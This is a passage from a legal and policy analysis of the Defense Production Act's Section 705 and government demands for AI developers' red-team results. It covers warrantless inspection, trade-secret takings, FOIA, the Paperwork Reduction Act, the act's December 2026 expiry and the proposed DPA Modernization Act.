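*Patel* matters most for on-site inspection. The LibreTexts textbook chapter *Administrative Searches* describes a 1967 decision holding that businesses have a right to be free from unreasonable official entry onto their private commercial property. If BIS inspectors arrived unannounced and asked to examine the computers that store a model, the developer could refuse to admit them until they had a warrant or court order.

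The government might answer that AI developers belong to a "closely regulated" industry, where inspectors can sometimes enter without a warrant. The Supreme Court has recognized only four such industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. Justia's *Searches and Inspections in Noncriminal Cases* notes that the Court declined to extend this standard to hotels in *Patel*, even though hotels need licenses and must follow many rules. Frontier developers have far fewer rules specific to them, so the argument should fail for now.

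### Trade secrets

The leading case on safety data as property is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), which concerned pesticides. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data that it had to submit to the EPA. It sued because the law let the EPA publish much of the data and use it to assess competitors' products. The U.S. Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, so the Fifth Amendment may require the government to pay if it takes them.

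Whether the government had to pay depended on what it had promised when Monsanto submitted the data. From October 1972 to September 1978, the law explicitly protected data that companies marked as trade secrets, so disclosing those data could be a taking. Monsanto had no claim for data it submitted before that period, when the law gave no such guarantee, or afterward, when the law gave notice that the EPA might disclose companies' results.

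Section 705's confidentiality rule would put a developer between these positions. If BIS published a protected red-team report without finding that national defense required it, the company would have a strong claim. If BIS made that finding, the government would argue that the statute had warned the company of possible disclosure. But the Court stressed that Monsanto chose to submit its data in exchange for permission to sell pesticides. A developer that answers a compulsory survey gets no such benefit, so a judge should be slower to conclude that it accepted the risk.

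Even a strong takings claim would not stop BIS from collecting the report, because *Monsanto* held that a company can seek compensation after a lawful taking but cannot block it. Compensation is also a poor remedy if attack prompts leak. If a thief obtained prompts that made a model write working malware, the developer might recover the value of its lost secret, but the payment would not help a hospital whose computers the malware had disabled.

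Sharing the report with another agency would probably not be a taking, because competitors would gain nothing. The general law that punishes federal employees for disclosing trade secrets offers little extra protection. In *Monsanto*, the Court said the law does not guarantee confidentiality or give any assurance that an agency won't use the data internally.

An outside contractor creates a bigger risk, especially if it also tests models for the developer's rivals. The criminal rule in Section 705(d) should cover contractors, since it applies to "any person" who willfully discloses protected information, but it would be hard to prove that a tester had reused an idea from the results. A developer should ask BIS to name its contractors and bar them from using the results in other work.

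A journalist or an attacker could also request the report under the Freedom of Information Act. Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information. It should cover prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, because the developer keeps them private and they reveal how its product works. Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects, and Section 705(d) is a reasonable candidate. However, a requester could argue that the section's national-defense exception leaves officials too much discretion.

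Neither exemption depends on whether the information is dangerous. A developer should therefore mark its attack prompts as confidential and put them in a separate file, so that an official who released the success rates would not release the prompts by mistake.

### The Paperwork Reduction Act

The Paperwork Reduction Act applies when an agency puts identical questions to ten or more persons, including companies. Under Office of Management and Budget (OMB) regulations, the total includes everyone the agency addresses within 12 months, whether or not they answer. A survey of fifteen developers is therefore covered.

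The Paperwork Reduction Act covers requests for information from ten or more persons, but BIS could not easily avoid it by pointing out that a survey went to only eight frontier developers. The regulations presume that a survey of all or most of an industry involves at least ten persons, and they treat any reporting duty in a general regulation as if it does.

A company can defend itself at any point, including in court, by showing that the survey lacked a valid control number or that BIS failed to tell recipients they need not answer a survey without one. But BIS could then get a number and send the survey again. The Paperwork Reduction Act, which requires the number, exempts investigations of specific companies, so BIS might argue that the Act does not apply to a later subpoena against a single company that refused to answer.

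BIS has standing approval for industry surveys, so its survey is unlikely to lack an OMB control number. A developer could still argue that OMB approved routine business questions with a few additions, not a demand for thousands of attack transcripts. That argument is reasonable if the survey is mostly about red-team results, but it fails if OMB reviewed the actual questionnaire.

### Which objections would work against a careful demand

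A company might also argue that the demand violates the First Amendment by compelling it to speak. Rozenshtein considers a related argument against forced retraining unsettled, but a compelled-speech argument would be weaker against a confidential request for facts.

A well-drafted demand would ask only for existing results of cyberattack tests, explain how a one-time study of defense suppliers would use them, and carry a valid control number. BIS would also have checked that no other agency could supply the data. The table ranks a developer's objections to such a demand from strongest to weakest.

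| Objection | What the developer could realistically win |
|---|---|
| BIS wants more detail than it needs | A sample instead of every transcript, with the most dangerous prompts kept at the company |
| Section 705 does not cover the results | Complete victory, but a judge would probably reject the argument |
| The company must have review before inspection or punishment | A delay until a judge rules |
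| The results are trade secrets | Safer handling, and perhaps compensation if BIS breaks its promise |
| The survey violates the Paperwork Reduction Act | Nothing, if the control number is valid |
| The government is compelling speech | Probably nothing |

A badly drafted demand would change which objection is strongest. If BIS demanded the results of every safety test each quarter, including tests for hiring bias, the strongest objection would be that Section 705 does not cover the results. If inspectors tried to enter without a warrant, the developer's best argument would rest on *Patel*.

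## Expiry and renewal of the act

All of these objections apply only if Section 705 is in force. Most of the DPA is temporary, and its main powers will end on December 11, 2026, unless Congress extends them again. As of December 7, Congress had not agreed on a bill to extend them.

### What expires and what does not

Section 717 contains the act's sunset. It ends Titles I, III and VII on a stated date, apart from four sections that Congress has made permanent. The government's compiled text of the act lists them:

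- Section 104, which forbids wage and price controls without Congress's approval and limits the use of Title I for chemical or biological weapons;
- Section 707, which protects companies from liability for obeying DPA orders;
- Section 708, on voluntary agreements;
- Section 721, on reviews of foreign investment.

AI developers could still share red-team results under a Section 708 agreement during a lapse in the act. Section 104, which might matter to a biological test, lets only the President or a cabinet-rank official the President designates use Title I to involve a private company in biological warfare capabilities. If officials used a rated order to make a developer's model write instructions for a pathogen, the developer might cite that limit. The argument is weak, because a test meant to prevent an attack is hardly a warfare capability.

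If the act lapses, Section 717(c) still allows the government to carry out contracts and guarantees it has already made, and Section 706(b) still allows courts to hear cases about earlier violations. A developer that willfully ignored a survey due on December 1 could face prosecution even if the act lapsed ten days later.

### Why renewal gives Congress leverage

Because the DPA has a sunset, the President needs a new law to keep his powers under it, and Congress can attach conditions to that law. If the act were permanent, the President could veto any bill that narrowed it, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override him.

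That leverage depends on whether Congress would let the act lapse. The Trump administration has a strong reason to prevent a lapse. The Defense Department requested about $30.4 billion for the DPA in its fiscal year 2027 budget, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

But members of Congress also benefit from the act. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes a $1 billion fund that Republicans created in 2025. In October 2026 the administration announced $42 million from it for a gas pipeline supported by Representative Mike Lawler, a Republican in a close race. The money remains available until September 30, 2027, but new awards also require Title III to be in force. Members who hope to announce similar projects therefore have little reason to delay renewal over AI reports that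 BIS no longer collects.

### The two-year tail of Section 705

Section 705 entitles the President to obtain information "while this Act is in effect and for a period of two years thereafter". Taken at face value, those words would let BIS demand red-team results for two years after most of the act had expired. But Section 717 ends all of Title VII except three named sections, and Section 705, which is in Title VII, is not one of them.

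A developer would argue that Section 705 does not survive the sunset, since Congress exempted other parts of Title VII but not that section. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists only the four permanent sections as exempt.

The government has the better argument. If Section 705 ended with the rest of Title VII, the two-year clause would never have any effect, because the power would disappear just as the two years began. Courts try to avoid readings that make some of a statute's words useless, and they usually let a specific provision prevail over a general one. Section 705's absence from the list is also easy to explain, since the list covers provisions that never expire and Section 705 does expire, but later than the rest of Title VII.

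A 1975 law contains another exception not on the list. It provides that the expiration of the DPA does not affect the President's power under Section 101(c) to give priority to energy contracts.

Because four sections are permanent, officials might claim that "this Act" is always in effect and that Section 705 therefore never expires. That reading would again make the two-year clause useless and would defeat the sunset. "This Act" more plausibly refers here to the act's temporary powers.

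The question has received little attention, and neither of the act's two most recent lapses seems to have produced a ruling on it. The clause suits a law that once controlled prices, since an inspector might discover overcharging only after the controls had ended and would still need the shop's books. It is less clear what the clause allows officials to start after the act has lapsed.

BIS's current survey of 3D printing, which Newsroom America reported 25 days before the deadline, is a good test case. If the act lapsed, a company whose answers were due afterward would not yet have violated anything, so the government could not rely on Section 706(b). BIS would need the two-year clause to require an answer.

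During a lapse, BIS would find it harder to justify a new survey of AI developers, because the survey must still serve the enforcement or administration of the act. Some of that work would continue, such as completing old contracts, investigating past violations and supervising voluntary agreements. If the Pentagon were still receiving a model under a rated order it had placed before the lapse, BIS could reasonably ask for the model's reliability tests. BIS would have trouble justifying a study of whether to finance safer models, because Title III would no longer allow new financing.

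The government could reply that the 2003 sentence makes industry studies part of the authority "under this section", and that Congress might restore the other powers at any time. This argument would be fairly convincing during a six-week lapse, but much less so after eighteen months.

The two-year clause appears only in the sentence that entitles the President to information. The criminal penalty and the confidentiality rule are in separate subsections without it. A court would probably treat the whole section as surviving, since it would be odd for Congress to let officials collect trade secrets with no duty to protect them. But judges tend to read criminal laws narrowly, so prosecutors would take a risk by charging a company for refusing a demand during a lapse. A developer that received such a demand should ask BIS to promise confidentiality in writing before sending any attack prompts.

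### From a six-year renewal to a ten-week one

In the past 40 years Congress has let the act lapse at least twice, from October 1990 to August 1991 and from October to November 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) notes that the renewals of 2014 and 2018 lasted five and six years. The latest ones have been far shorter:

| Law | New expiry date |
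|---|---|
| Defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019 (Public Law 115-232), enacted in 2018 | September 30, 2025 |
| No extension in force, October to November 2025 | |
| Public Law 119-37, November 2025 | January 30, 2026 |
| Defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 (Public Law 119-60), December 2025 | September 30, 2026 |
| Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2027 (H.R. 6500), September 2026 | December 11, 2026 |

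Congress could have avoided the 2025 lapse by passing S. 1452, a Senate bill that would have extended the act for a year without other changes. The Congressional Research Service notes that a short extension can give members more time to consider amendments, but so far members have mostly passed another short extension instead.

The latest extension came in a stopgap, a law that funds the government for a few weeks or months while Congress negotiates. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft dated August 2, replaced the DPA's September expiry date with December 11 and changed nothing else in the act. According to APPA, which represents public power utilities, the Senate passed the stopgap 90 to 6 on August 8, and the House later passed it 370 to 48.

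### The December 2026 deadline

Government funding expires on the same day as the DPA. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, reported on November 30 that another stopgap was the most likely outcome. The administration had reportedly suggested funding the government through March 31, while some Democrats wanted a February end date.

By December 7 the House and Senate were pursuing different plans. *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown* (Rosenberg, 2026) describes a Senate package that would combine funding into early 2027 with the annual defense bill, a farm bill and other measures. House Republican leaders reportedly preferred a separate funding bill, and the House Freedom Caucus, a group of hard-line conservatives, demanded a "clean" one.

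Either plan could extend the DPA, since Congress has recently used both a defense bill and a stopgap to do so. The DPA expires on the same date as government funding, but a funding bill with no other provisions would keep federal agencies open and let the DPA lapse. Rosenberg's incomplete list of likely additions to the Senate package does not include the act. Another extension of a few months seems more likely than a long renewal, because Congress has little time left and has already agreed to short extensions three times in a little over a year.

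### Attempts to keep the act away from AI

In early 2024, Republicans who objected to the AI reports discussed using the act's next renewal to stop them. The act was due to expire in September 2025, which gave them a clear opportunity. At the March 2024 hearing, Representative Mace complained that the 2023 order had no sunset. That was true, but the order could have lasted at most the disputed two years after the power it depended on expired.

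After Trump revoked the order, a statutory ban on the reports was no longer urgent. By the time a House subcommittee held its June 2025 hearing on the act, BIS had no AI reporting program for Congress to stop. The revocation helped opponents of the reports, but without a ban in the statute, a later President could issue a similar order.

Members of Congress have introduced bills to bar particular uses of the DPA, but the Congressional Research Service's lists of example bills include none on AI. Its examples from 2023 and 2024 include one bill to bar the use of the DPA for electric vehicles and another to bar its use for solar panels. Its examples from the Congress that began in 2025 include bills to protect fossil fuel companies from being denied aid and to add housing to the definition of national defense. Both lists are only samples, so a member may have introduced a bill on AI, but opposition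 to the AI reports does not seem to have produced a serious effort to change the statute.

### The DPA Modernization Act of 2026

The main proposal for a long renewal is H.R. 7688, the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Representative Warren Davidson introduced it with two fellow Republicans and two Democrats on February 25, 2026, the day after Defense Secretary Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic. The House Committee on Financial Services approved an amended version by 41 votes to 0 and reported it to the full House on April 15.

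The bill's most important change for AI developers is a small edit to Section 705, which gives the President power to obtain information. The Congressional Research Service's overview of the bill does not mention this edit. The bill deletes the words "or appropriate, in his discretion," so that officials could demand only information "necessary" to enforce or administer the act. For industry studies, the section now covers information the President obtains "in order to" perform a study, but under the bill the information would have to be "essential" to the study.

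The government would rely most on these words in court. Today BIS can argue that full transcripts of a cyberattack test are "appropriate" and that the President has discretion to decide so. Under the bill, a developer could argue that the transcripts were not essential because a summary and a sample would do, and a judge would have less reason to defer to the President's view. A court would probably still uphold a narrow demand for success rates. The bill would not change the two-year clause.

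The maximum fine for willfully refusing a demand would rise from $10,000 to $100,000, as would the fine for an official who disclosed confidential answers. The maximum prison term would not change. Even the higher fine would do little to deter a frontier developer from refusing.

The bill would also bar officials from using Section 705 to obtain sensitive personal information, meaning identifiable information whose loss or disclosure could cause a person substantial harm, embarrassment, inconvenience or unfairness. This would not affect most red-team results, because testers write the prompts. The limit could matter if BIS asked for records of how real customers had misused a model, since people tell chatbots about their health, money and marriages. A developer might have to remove identifying details before sending the conversations, or could refuse to send them.

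A company could challenge an action under the act only in the federal appeals court in Washington. An AI developer in California could no longer start in a local trial court, the way Anthropic successfully did in its dispute over the supply chain designation. The government would still have to go to a district court to enforce a subpoena, so a developer that waited for a subpoena could probably raise its objections there.

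The bill would also make the Administrative Procedure Act's ordinary rulemaking section apply to DPA regulations again. This would make little difference to a one-time survey, but it would give opponents of a quarterly reporting rule more procedures to enforce.

The Congressional Research Service concludes that, under the bill, the President could invoke Title I only to address a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. But the bill's text places these conditions in Section 101(b), which applies only when the government controls the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. The bill would also limit such control to one year, with a possible extension of up to 180 days.

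An ordinary rated order, including one for an AI evaluation, would not seem to require an emergency. But the bill would remove "or appropriate" from the main power in Section 101(a) as well, so the President would have to consider the order necessary to promote the national defense.

The bill would add "public health emergency preparedness and response activities" to the definition of national defense. The government could then more easily obtain biological test results by arguing that they help officials prepare for an outbreak, whether a terrorist or a careless hobbyist causes it. Child-safety tests would still fall outside the act unless officials could plausibly treat the problem as a public health emergency.

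**Emerging technology.** The bill would create a subcommittee of the Defense Production Act Committee, a group of officials from several agencies. The subcommittee would choose which technologies to cover after considering six fields, including AI. It would study how those technologies might affect activities essential to national defense, and how agencies and industry could use them to become more efficient and close supply chain gaps. The effects it studied could include dangers, but the bill does not give the subcommittee power to collect red-team results.

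The bill would extend the act for five years by changing "2026" to "2031" in Section 717. When the committee reported the bill, this meant the act would expire on September 30, 2031. The stopgap has since changed the month and day, so the same edit would now set the expiry at December 11, 2031, unless Congress corrected it.

The bill has made little progress since the unanimous vote. The Congressional Research Service found that nobody had introduced a Senate version by August 13. The annual defense bill is the obvious alternative, since past ones included the renewals of 2018 and December 2025. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) shows that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defense bill, but the Senate's had only come out of committee.

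It is uncertain whether the final defense bill will include any of H.R. 7688. The Senate Banking Committee, which has jurisdiction over the DPA, would normally expect a say in changes this large. If Congress does not enact H.R. 7688 before the current session ends in early January, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### What the bill's near-silence could tell a court

Both sides in a lawsuit might use this history. The government could argue that Congress knew BIS had used Section 705 to survey AI developers in 2024, and approved by renewing the section three times without forbidding such surveys. Courts sometimes treat renewal as approval, but mostly when the meaning of a statute was already well settled, and one survey, an unfinished rule and a revoked order did not settle the meaning of Section 705.

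The form of the renewals further weakens the argument. According to the Congressional Record (2026), H.R. 6500 was originally a bill about trade with Africa, but the Senate had replaced its text with a stopgap by the time it reached the House. The Senate draft put the DPA extension between an extension for foreign food aid and another for fees under the chemical safety law. It is unrealistic to conclude that the 370 representatives who voted for the bill were endorsing a theory about red-team reports.

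H.R. 7688 does not mention AI reporting, but this omission is not evidence that Congress repeatedly refused to authorize it. A developer might argue that Congress would have mentioned AI reporting if it wanted BIS to have that power. The committee knew that AI mattered to defense, since it listed AI for the new subcommittee, and it had seven weeks to amend the bill after the widely reported threat against Anthropic. But that threat concerned the use of a model, not its test results, and the committee had no active reporting program to approve or reject.

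The bill's deletions from Section 705 would be much better evidence, but only if Congress enacted them. A judge could then reasonably conclude that Congress wanted officials to show a real need for what they demand from anyone, including AI developers. If the bill failed, the government might argue that Congress had considered and rejected this stricter standard. That inference would be weak, because every voting member of the committee supported the bill and it may fail only because Congress runs out of time.
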